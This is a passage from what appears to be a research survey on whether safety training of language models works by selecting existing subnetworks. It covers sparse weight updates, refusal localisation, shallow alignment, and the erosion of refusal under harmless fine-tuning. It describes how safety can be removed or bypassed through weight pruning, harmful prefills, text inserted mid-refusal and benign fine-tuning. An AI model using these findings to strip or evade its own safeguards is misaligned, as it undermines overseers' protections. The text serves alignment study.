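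Part of the gain from the 76% starting score may come from differences in prompts or in how the answers were scored. In the paper's second set of experiments, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure taken from earlier work, and training 13 numbers raises it to 91.8%. The harder tests are better evidence. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion, so 26 bytes were enough for about two-thirds of the full improvement.

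Such tiny updates worked only in the larger models, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They also suggest that the model had already learned the mathematics and mainly learned a new style, such as writing longer solutions. The main result started from an instruction-tuned model, so it shows how little was needed after earlier post-training and may not hold for a base model.

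### One push per layer

A small update could still work in many ways inside the network. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested one specific way. They began with ordinary low-rank adapters, which add the vector ΔW·z to a layer's output, where z is the incoming vector. If μ is the average of z over many inputs, this splits into

ΔW·z = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z − μ)

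An adapter's effect can be split into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. On 17 tasks with 18 models, the constant part alone kept 85% of the adapter's gain and the varying part alone kept 61%, so their effects overlap.

Gröger and colleagues then trained a constant directly. Their shift adapter adds one vector to the residual stream after each layer, the same for every input and token, and leaves the weights frozen. Its average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for a low-rank adapter and 0.620 for the unadapted models. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the shift adapter had about 43,000 trainable numbers and the low-rank adapter had 9.2 million. Most of the 18 models were instruction-tuned, but the three base models gave similar results, with average accuracies of 0.748 with the shift adapter, 0.743 with the low-rank adapter and 0.592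 with neither.

Adding a constant can affect different inputs differently because the later layers are not linear. Suppose a unit outputs h − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and any output above 0 leads to a refusal. If h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, the unit outputs 0 for both. Adding 1.5 to h in both cases raises the output to 0.5 for the harmful request but leaves it at 0 for the harmless one. The added constant is the same for both, so the difference in output must come from the frozen network.

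This makes the shift adapter better evidence that the model already had the abilities than another kind of small adapter would be. But it suggests that fine-tuning pushes the model's activations rather than masking part of the network, because every weight stays on and keeps its value. A mask could imitate some pushes, since switching off a neuron whose output hardly varies subtracts nearly the same vector every time, but Gröger and colleagues did not look for such masks.

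They also tested behaviours that no model could have learned in pretraining, including a made-up cipher and a table that assigned an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet. Low-rank adapters cut down to their constant part kept 74% of the gain on these arbitrary rules, compared with 88% on traits such as answering in French and 92% on simple operations such as repeating the last word. A lower figure for the arbitrary rules is expected, but 74% is still a lot for behaviours the model could not have learned in pretraining.

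Success on new inputs is much better evidence of an existing ability than the small size of the update, because a constant shift can store new facts. A shift adapter trained directly on a table could hold about 200 entries but could not generalize beyond them. After training on 8 of the 26 letters, it answered 28% of prompts correctly for those letters and 0.1% for the others. By contrast, after training on 8 examples of a trait, it kept 59% of the gain from 80 examples, measured on new instructions.

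After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a low-rank adapter could make OLMo-2-7B answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, but a shift adapter, which applies a constant push, managed only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter managed 38 to 41. A low-rank adapter can produce a behaviour before a shift adapter can, so the low-rank adapter's success alone does not show that the ability was ready for use.

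Refusal was not among the 26 tasks and behaviours in the main experiments, or in a further list of 75 behaviours, mostly languages, historical periods, characters and formats. The closest in form to refusal was an instruction to repeat the input only when a condition holds. In a separate comparison, the shift adapter did this correctly 78% of the time, compared with 99% for repeating every input.

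### Random changes to the weights

If a base model needs only a small change to its weights, random changes might sometimes help. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights of language models and measured how often this improved a score. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, improvements were more common in larger models. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. Gan and Isola conclude that a large pretrained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists.

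Gan and Isola turned this into a training method without gradual learning. It makes 5,000 copies of a model, adds different random noise to each, scores them on a small set of examples, and lets the best 50 vote on each answer. The method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning given the same amount of training computation. A program can regenerate the noise from a random seed, so identifying one of the 5,000 copies takes about 12 bits, and identifying 50 of them takes about 400. Gan and Isola acknowledge that part of the gain comes from better formatting of answers.

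In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues replied in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that the method works but does not need specialist models with weights near the original's. Changing a single layer produced much of the gain. They then froze the model and changed only its output scores. For each copy, they drew one random number per token in the vocabulary and added these same numbers to the scores at every step. They also tested voting among 50 randomly sampled answers from the unchanged model. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct.

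| Test | Unchanged model | Random weights, 5,000 copies | Random output scores, 1,000 copies | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |

With 1,000 copies each, the gap on MATH-500 was wider, with random output scores reaching 81.3% and random weights 74.7%. Dufour and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from producing varied answers and voting on them, while choosing good copies matters mainly for weaker models. They do not rule out that useful specialists exist near the pretrained weights. The reply is still compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis, because a frozen model that scores 18 points higher after random changes to its output scores had more ability than its usual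 answers showed. But it removes a reason to look for that ability in a particular set of weights.

Random search was also much less successful at finding specific behaviours. When Gröger and colleagues repeated it on GSM8K, it found improved copies of 12 of their 18 models. When they searched for nine behaviours, it had any success in eight models. In those eight, it succeeded in none of the cases where only a narrow range of pushes worked, and in 17% of the cases where the widest range worked.

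### From mathematics to refusal

Any change that makes a model give the right answer to a mathematics problem more often is an improvement, but safety training has to raise refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones. The refusal rates that Kissane and colleagues measured show how much harder this is to achieve by simply shifting the model's output towards refusal.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that each harmful request is as likely to be refused as any other, and likewise for harmless requests. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 9.75. The same factor would raise the refusal rate for harmless requests from 3% to about 23%. The chat models stayed at 3%, so their training did more than raise the odds of refusal equally for all requests. A push inside the network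 could still explain this difference, as in the example of the unit with a threshold. However, adding the refusal direction to two base models also made them refuse many harmless requests.

The refusal direction may have been a poor choice of shift. Gröger and colleagues found that trained shifts scored 0.68 on average across their nine behaviours, while the best directions calculated from differences in activations scored 0.17. A trained shift might therefore separate harmful from harmless requests better than the refusal direction did. Testing this would require training a shift on a base model, with the same controls as for a refusal mask.

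The results with 13-number updates are harder to apply to safety training because they depended on reinforcement learning. Updates that small worked much less well with supervised fine-tuning, which produced almost all of Olmo 3's safety improvement. Refusals might be easier to learn with so few numbers than mathematical solutions, since they use a few stock phrases and contain less detail to store, but the mathematics experiments can't show whether they are.

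Task complexity is also based on an average score over a fixed range of inputs. By that measure, refusal in Olmo 3's base model can be very simple, as the short "Okay" opening showed. But people who try to get around safety training choose requests that exploit the model's weaknesses, so a program that does well on ordinary requests may fail on theirs. Raising the target score or including disguised requests would make the task more complex, but nobody knows by how much. For safety, Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead suggest using task complexity to measure how much easier a released model makes a dangerous task.

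### Why a short description is not a selection

A program's length in bits doesn't limit how much computation it does. A program of a few kilobytes could contain one page of rules and an instruction to train the model for weeks on its own judgements of which answers follow the rules. That training could reorganise the whole network. The data-based programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues work somewhat like this, since they store compressed examples and fine-tune the model on them.

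Go is an extreme case because networks can learn it from random weights. A program containing the rules of the game and a learning algorithm is short, even though the starting network has no Go ability for training to select. The definition excludes such cases by requiring that the task be complex without the model. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues say this complexity is difficult to estimate, so their experiments measure only how short the program becomes with the model.

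A short description is also weak evidence about how many weights change. The 13 numbers of Morris and colleagues change practically every weight in the matrices they adapt, and the 12 bits that identify a random copy change every weight in the model. A mask that keeps 1% of the neurons may need thousands of times as many bits as the random copy. A gate can also have a short description, like the earlier one that consisted of a single added weight.

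## Do the changed weights form a small, fixed part of the network?

Researchers can count how many weights training has changed. A 2025 count suggested that reinforcement learning leaves most of a language model's weights unchanged, which seems to support the subnetwork view, but much of that result comes from the way computers round numbers. Even an accurate count would not show which weights matter for safety. Separate searches for those weights agree more on the broad parts of the network involved than on the individual weights.

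### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares released models before and after reinforcement learning. Across ten models and seven training methods, including DPO, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. SFT left only 6 to 15% unchanged. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model family, and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a base model trained to reason with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86.0% of the weights stayed the same.

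The changed weights were spread about evenly across almost every weight matrix, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The updates were also nearly full-rank, so they did not consist of a few simple patterns, unlike those of a low-rank adapter.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training but let it change only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted models scored slightly higher on average than those from the first run, at 41.9% versus 40.3% with DPO and 72.2% versus 69.8% with PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate steps of reasoning. The tests covered law, logic, science and mathematics, and did not measure refusal.

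The restricted and unrestricted models also had nearly the same weights. With a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. But most of this agreement was guaranteed. In the PRIME experiment, about 80% of the weights had not changed in the first run and were frozen in the second. The 9.5% that differed were nearly half of the weights that the second run could change.

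The first run also supplied the list of weights for the second, so the experiment does not show that the starting model determines which weights change. Comparing separate runs is a better test. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed, the two sets of changed weights had an overlap of 0.43, compared with 0.22 for random sets of the same size. When the data and the algorithm differed as well, the overlap was 0.27, compared with 0.09 by chance. The starting model has some influence, but most of the weights that changed in either run did not change in both.

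### Changes too small to register

Most language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The gaps between the values it can store are wider for larger numbers. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring values are 1/256 (about 0.0039) apart.

The earlier unit had a weight of 0.5. Suppose one training step adds 0.000003 to it, a typical amount in reinforcement learning. The exact result is 0.500003, but the next value above 0.5 that bfloat16 can store is 0.50390625, so the computer rounds the result back to 0.5 and the update is lost. Only a change of more than half the gap, about 0.00195, would alter the stored weight, and that would take about 650 such steps in the same direction. A weight of 0.02, a more typical size in a language model, would need about 20.

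Training software usually avoids losing these small updates by keeping a second copy of the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format. FP32 values near 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart, so small updates can add up in that copy. But the model computes its answers with the rounded copy, so a weight can change at every step in the FP32 copy while staying the same in the rounded one.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, meaning that training pushed them in some direction. Yet about 99% of the rounded weights did not change. In *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the share of weights that changed in one step of training a 30-billion-parameter model depended almost entirely on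 the number format:

| Format | Weights that change in one step |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 99.46% |
| FP16, a 16-bit format with smaller gaps than bfloat16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8, an 8-bit format | 0.07% |

Hu and colleagues found nearly the same contrast between FP32 and bfloat16 in four other kinds of reinforcement learning. These figures are for single steps, so they are not comparable with the share of weights that change over a whole run. But if almost every FP32 weight changes at each step, very few can remain untouched by the end.

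Mukherjee and colleagues had interpreted their result differently, reporting that about 70% of the weights in the PRIME run never received an update. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the rounding explanation by raising the learning rate, so that more updates were large enough to change the stored weights. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

The original count of unchanged weights was also somewhat too high because Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Neighbouring bfloat16 values below about 0.002 are closer together than that, so the count included some weights whose stored values had changed.

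A released model that runs in bfloat16 uses only the rounded weights, so any change that rounding removed has no effect on its answers. The comparison therefore still shows that a sparse update is enough to produce the trained behaviour. It does not show that training changed only those weights, because rounding could have removed smaller changes to the others. A sparse update also differs from a mask, which only removes weights and does not change the values of the rest.

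### The difference from supervised fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues counted again with a stricter rule, treating a weight as unchanged only if its bfloat16 value was exactly the same. Reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8%. In the clearest comparison, the same base model, Qwen3-14B, was trained on mathematics with each method separately until the results were about equally good. Reinforcement learning left 68.3% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 18.8%.

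The difference is real, but reinforcement learning may not cause it. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 91.2% of a model's weights stayed the same after SFT on answers selected from its own output, but only 7 to 8% did after DPO on text unlike the model's own. They suggest that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. Learning rates probably matter too. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning usually needs lower learning rates than SFT, and their own training became unstable when they raised the rate above about 0.000005.

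The sparsity of reinforcement learning may therefore be a poor guide to the stage that matters most for safety, which in Olmo 3 was SFT. If that stage resembled the SFT runs measured here, it changed most of the weights. Safety training on refusals the model writes itself, as in *How I Aligned Your Model*, might change far fewer weights.

Reinforcement learning tends to change weights in similar places. Zhu and colleagues compared five versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each trained on different data. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights had an average overlap of 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The weights that changed in most runs formed stripes along the rows or columns of the matrices.

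Rounding probably explains some of this agreement. It is more likely to erase a small update to a large weight than to a small one, so the same small weights would tend to change in every run even if the updates had nothing else in common. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights were overrepresented among those that changed. They also found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid what they call principal weights, the largest entries in a matrix rebuilt from only its strongest patterns. When they trained only the weights that were either small or not principal, training went almost as it did without restrictions. However, those weights were not a small part of the network, since they made up about 70% of the parameters.

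In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rewrote two layers of a model, changing the individual weights but not the function the network computed. After training, the changed weights in those layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only as much as chance would predict. They take this as evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights determines where updates land. But some drop in overlap was to be expected, because a given position in a rewritten matrix no longer has the same role in the computation. The experiment also shows a limit to any account based on individual weights, including masks, because two networks can behave identically and still need different lists of weights to describe the same change.

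Even when two runs change the same weights, the changes can be unrelated. If one run adds 0.1 to each of two weights, and another adds 0.1 to the first and subtracts 0.1 from the second, the overlap is 1 but the updates are at right angles. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning were nearly at right angles in almost every layer, while the updates of models trained by SFT shared more of their main directions.

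### Searching for the weights behind refusal

A weight can matter for safety without having changed much, so other researchers look for the weights that refusal depends on. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied two Llama 2 chat models in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored each weight for its importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary instructions, then selected those that were important only to refusals, about 3% of the weights. When these weights were removed, the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse rose from zero to more than 90%, while accuracy on six general tests fell only slightly.

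In a second version of the experiment, Wei and colleagues looked at patterns that extend across a whole weight matrix, called ranks, and found that about 2.5% of them were specific to safety. They also froze the selected weights during further training, but this protected safety only when the training changed the model slightly, which suggests that a model can learn new ways to bypass the original mechanism.

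The 3% figure leaves out some of what refusal requires, because Wei and colleagues deliberately excluded weights that also matter for other tasks. The figure also depends on the method. Li and Kim's safety-critical units and Yu and colleagues' refusal masks covered smaller shares of their models. Orgad and colleagues studied a different function, writing harmful answers, and the weights they linked to it were thousands of times fewer.

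If refusal depends on a fixed set of weights, different examples of harmful requests should lead to the same set. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, using four published methods and ten sets of harmful requests. They measured the overlap of the ten resulting regions by dividing the number of weights in all ten by the number in at least one. They then repeated the calculation without the weights that were also important for harmless instructions. Three of the methods gave results, and the table lists the two scores of Wei and colleagues separately.

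| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without generally useful parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, effect on the loss | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wei and colleagues, effect on a layer's output | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns of matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entries of low-rank adapters | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

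Li and colleagues describe most of these overlaps as low to moderate, and conclude that current methods do not find a stable region that is independent of the data. But the overlap measure is strict. If ten regions have an overlap of 0.29, at least 29% of each region appears in all the others. Ten random regions, each containing 1% of the weights, would share almost no weights.

Different searches find some of the same weights, but many of these are weights the model needs for almost anything, not just safety. In one test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the generally useful weights lowered the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18. For SafeNeuron on the same model, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16.

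The source of the harmful requests also mattered. Nine of the ten sets came from one large collection and the other from elsewhere. Li and colleagues applied SafeNeuron to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the sets one at a time. The last set added lowered the overlap by 3.3% when it came from the large collection and by 23.7% when it was the one from elsewhere. Agreement among samples from a single dataset can therefore make a region look more stable than it is.

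The lowest figure in the table, 0.01, may exaggerate the disagreement. It concerns the two thin matrices of a low-rank adapter. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, so two adapters could change a model in the same way even if their largest entries are in different places.

Low overlap also does not show that the regions do different jobs, since the partly different circuits that Yu and colleagues found could each produce refusals. Li and colleagues did not test whether their ten regions were interchangeable. They suggest that the regions may disagree because the relevant weights depend on the input, because the region has no sharp boundary, or because other neurons take over when some are frozen.

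### Directions that serve every kind of learning

Safety might depend on combinations of weights, which comparing individual weights would miss. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with its own direction, and the strongest of these directions span a subspace. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examined whether safety has its own subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

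Ponkshe and colleagues found the strongest directions in the difference between each base model and its aligned version. They then trained the aligned model further, either on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay along those directions. This made both kinds of training more effective than keeping the part along random directions did. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered much more for the harmful training than for the mathematics.

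The next experiment used a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Removing the same directions from the update made the model less harmful, but it also removed much of the improvement in mathematics and was no more selective than removing random directions. Any kind of change along the strongest directions in the alignment update therefore seems to have a large effect on the model.

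Comparing the updates directly gave a similar result. The updates from harmful training and mathematics training were the most similar, although alignment and harmful training might be expected to share the most directions because they push the same behaviour in opposite ways. Ponkshe and colleagues also trained base models only on answers labelled as safe, and that update was more similar to the mathematics update than to the harmful one. This is less surprising than it looks, because a safe answer need not be a refusal, and training on such answers also teaches a base model how to answer questions.

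Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate subspace in the activations either. Activations on harmful prompts were sometimes more similar to those on mathematics problems than to those on other harmful prompts. This finding and the work on refusal directions can both be right, because two clouds of points can spread over the same plane and still have different centres. The refusal direction connects the centres, while the subspace comparison mostly measures how the clouds spread. Ponkshe and colleagues also took activations from the last word of the model's answer, whereas the harmfulness and refusal signals discussed earlier came from the prompt.

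These results count against defences that try to protect safety by blocking changes in certain directions. They do not rule out a separate safety mechanism, because the tests would not detect one that depends on non-linear interactions between parts of the network.

### Moving aligned weights into a base model

Scoring weights does not show whether they are enough to produce refusals in another model. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, August 2026) tested this by replacing some of an unaligned model's weights with those of an aligned model that had the same architecture. The first pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a version of it with added safety training. The second was the base model Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained model derived from its instruction-tuned version, so these two models also differed in everything learned from instruction tuning.

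Zong and colleagues used only harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered, so replacing none of the unaligned model's weights would produce no refusals, and replacing all of them would always produce refusals. They tested replacing the MLP weights and the attention weights separately, with 30 prompts from each of three datasets.

| Model pair and dataset | Refusals with aligned attention weights | Refusals with aligned MLP weights |
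|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen, TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen, SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen, AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 17 |

The MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. In a larger test on the DeepSeek-Qwen pair, they produced 61 refusals out of 100, compared with 8 for the attention weights. The model with aligned MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while the one with aligned attention weights refused 2. These harmless prompts were all ones the aligned model had wrongly refused, so the figures overstate how often over-refusal would happen in ordinary use.

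The MLP weights have more effect partly because there are more of them. They outnumber the attention weights by about seven to one in the DeepSeek-Qwen models and four to one in the Llama models. In the larger test, they produced 7.6 times as many refusals as the attention weights, roughly in proportion to their number. So the MLP layers account for most of the transferable refusal, but an individual MLP weight does not clearly matter more than an individual attention weight. The two kinds also depend on each other. Separately, they accounted for at most 69 of the 100 refusals, and the rest required both kinds together or weights of some other kind.

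Zong and colleagues next divided the MLP layers into blocks of four and added aligned blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that led to the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, which covered both model pairs and all three datasets. In the larger test on the DeepSeek-Qwen pair, this block also produced the most refusals by itself, 13 out of 100. But the next best block produced 11, so refusal was only slightly more concentrated in layers 8 to 11.

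The two pairs also agree less closely than they appear to. In the Llama pair, layers 8 to 11 alone produced two refusals on one dataset, one on another and none on the third, where a tie-breaking rule decided which layers were chosen. The pairs also differed in which half of the network had more effect when replaced. Replacing the whole first half of the Llama model, attention included, produced 18 refusals out of 30 on TwinPrompt, while replacing the second half produced none. In the larger test of the DeepSeek-Qwen pair, replacing the second half produced 44 refusals out of 100, compared with 24 for the first half.

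The blocks also interact, so no block has a fixed share of refusal in these models. When Zong and colleagues replaced the eight Llama blocks one at a time, they got three refusals in total on TwinPrompt, but replacing all eight together produced 21. In the DeepSeek-Qwen pair, adding a seventh aligned block to the first six made the results worse, reducing refusals on the same dataset from 24 to 19 and raising wrongful refusals from 9 to 11.

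The evidence is more consistent about broad locations than about exact weights. Earlier results from Frank and from Orgad and colleagues also pointed to a limited range of layers. Li and colleagues tested a fourth method, which looks for layers that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. Its first stage gave consistent results across all ten datasets, but they could not reproduce the second stage, which is supposed to narrow the layers down.

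Refusal can therefore be concentrated in certain components without depending on one particular set of weights. This counts against the idea that safety training selects a single subnetwork. A weaker version of the idea is still possible, in which many different masks over roughly the same layers would each produce safe behaviour.

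## What shallow and easily lost safety shows

Safety training can leave a model that differs from its base mainly in the first few tokens of its replies to harmful requests, and then continues much as the base model would. Researchers call this shallow alignment. It is easy to lose, and further training can remove it even when the training text is harmless. Both findings show that harmful abilities survive safety training, but they are much weaker evidence about how the training suppresses those abilities. Some newer methods produce safety that is deeper and harder to remove.

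### Measuring the difference token by token

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused. At each position t of an answer y, both models read the request x and the answer so far, and the researchers measured how far their predictions for the next token differed:

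D(t) = KL( π_aligned(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Averaged over the requests, D(t) was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Suppose a reply can open only with a refusal or a harmful answer, and the base model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and the aligned model 99%. The divergence at the first token is about 2.2. If both models continue a harmful opening in the same way, the divergence is zero from then on. The aligned model would rarely begin a harmful answer, but it would finish one that someone else had begun. The real chat models came close to this, as their rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% when they were given more of a harmful answer to continue.

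Refusals are just as easy to continue. The two chat models opened about 96% of their replies to harmful requests with the same few phrases. When Qi and colleagues began the base models' replies with such a phrase, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. So the base models could already complete a refusal. This does not show that they knew when to refuse, since an apology also made Olmo 3's base model refuse most safe prompts.

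Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar curve for Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at the start and 0.5 later. They also counted the tokens to which a base model gives a higher probability than an aligned model does. In harmful contexts the count fell from about 45 at the start to 35 after the fifteenth token, and in harmless ones from 30 to 25. Some of the concentration at the start therefore seems to come from chat training in general. Most of the counted tokens were punctuation and formatting, which also suggests a broad change of style.

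### Why the change gathers at the start

Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything deeper than an opening refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, people rarely write answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening, so training seldom penalizes it for continuing one.

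The reweighting formula leads to a similar pattern. At the optimum, the probability of each next token is

π*(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) = π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) · V(y₁…yₜ) / V(y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where V is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might complete the answer. Once the opening settles whether the answer will be a refusal, V stops changing and every later token keeps its old probability. Perfect training can therefore also look shallow.

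But safety would be less shallow at the optimum than in real models if the base model sometimes refused after starting a harmful answer. Suppose it does so 1% of the time, a refusal earns one unit more reward than compliance, and β is 0.25. At the optimum, the aligned model would refuse about 36% of the time after such a start. Ordinary training may never reach that figure, because the model has to begin harmful answers before it can learn to abandon them.

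*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) derives shallowness from a language model's tendency to continue as it has begun. In SFT, each example pushes up the score of the correct next token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so a token with probability 0.05 gets a push of 0.95 and one with probability 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01. If the base model can already finish a refusal, SFT therefore mostly teaches it to start one.

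Their theorem assumes that, after some position, the base model gives every next token of the training answers a probability above 1 − ε, for a small ε. It also assumes a small enough step size and limits on the gradients and on how fast they change. Under these conditions, SFT or DPO keeps the model's predictions after that position close to those of the base model.

The result is weaker than it sounds. Because every answer is finite, the assumption about probabilities always holds if the chosen position is the end of the answer, so the theorem is informative only when the position is early. The permitted step size also shrinks as the number of steps grows, which limits how far training can move the weights in total. Finally, Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds on the first tokens and prove only that the later ones hardly change.

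Real models also satisfy the main assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues consider this high for ordinary language, because there are many ways to say the same thing, and say it supports a "soft" version of the assumption. But at a probability of 0.5, the push in SFT is still half its maximum, so the theorem can explain only part of the concentration.

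Bach and colleagues had given a different explanation in November 2025. They argued that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the computations behind them receive training signals from many parts of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only its own. This is true of the activations at early positions, but a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it does not follow that training must change the first tokens most.

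If a model's tendency to continue the preceding text is what matters, the start of a reply should not be special. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short stretch of harmful text into refusals that were already under way. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it then gave harmful output in more than 75% of cases, so the first few tokens of a reply do not permanently determine whether these models refuse.

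### Recognising harm in the middle of an answer

A model can represent an answer as harmful while continuing to write it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested several families of chat models by inserting the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at those markers, and it distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. Probes on the last token the model had written did consistently worse.

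The high accuracy is not very surprising, because by then the conversation contains openly harmful text. A simpler version of the method, which involves no training, is better evidence about safety training. Inserting the markers alone made most well-aligned models refuse in the middle of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 tokens of a harmful answer, but with the markers it refused over 95% even after 500 tokens.

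Late in a reply, recognising harm can therefore still lead these models to refuse, but mainly at the markers where a reply normally begins. This resembles a gate that acts at certain positions. The effect on the output can be shallow even when the model's internal representation of harm is not.

### How harmless training erodes refusal

Further training on ordinary, harmless instructions can weaken refusal within a few steps. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmless examples. Harmful answers rose from nearly 0% to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples and those that pushed the weights least against safety did about as much damage as those that pushed most against it. The main cause here therefore cannot be a few unusual examples that conflict with safety, which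 is a common explanation.

A general shift towards compliance could produce the same imbalance. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, and training multiplies the odds of compliance by 100 for both. The model then refuses 33% of harmful requests and about 0.03% of harmless ones. The drop in refusals of harmless requests would hardly change its score on a test of general ability.

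Guo and colleagues found something similar when they decoded the activations after each layer of a model into next-token scores. They compared the scores of words that usually open refusals with those of words that usually open compliant answers. After the harmless training, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. They conclude that the model still represents harm and that the training disturbed the routing from that representation to refusal.

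They tried to locate the disturbance by copying activations between the versions of the model from before and after harmless training, and found that the final layer had the strongest effect. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the activations after the final layer almost completely determine the next token, whatever caused them. Their evidence that refusal is recoverable is also mixed. A few safety examples restored it. Supplying a refusal-style opening also partly restored it, halving the rate of harmful answers, but Qi and colleagues had shown that such an opening works on base models too, so this recovery does not show that the effects of safety training survived.

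Guo and colleagues also measured curvature, or how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in the weights. Safety training made the model about 100 times flatter in most layers. The harmless training then made the last layer's MLP output matrix 11.2 times sharper for refusals, compared with 1.2 times for science answers. The middle layers became even flatter. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the output side of the network had become fragile.

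Their curvature measure uses squared gradients, which shrink as the probability p of a refusal rises. If the typical value of 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the squared gradients fall by a factor of 100 even if nothing else changes. The flattening may therefore mostly show that the model had learned to refuse. This does not explain why the sharpening appeared only in the last layers.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) proposed another explanation, based on curvature, in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They assume that safety depends sharply on a small set of directions in the space of possible weights, and that harmless training at first moves the model in other directions. But as the weights change, the direction of training can bend towards the sensitive directions.

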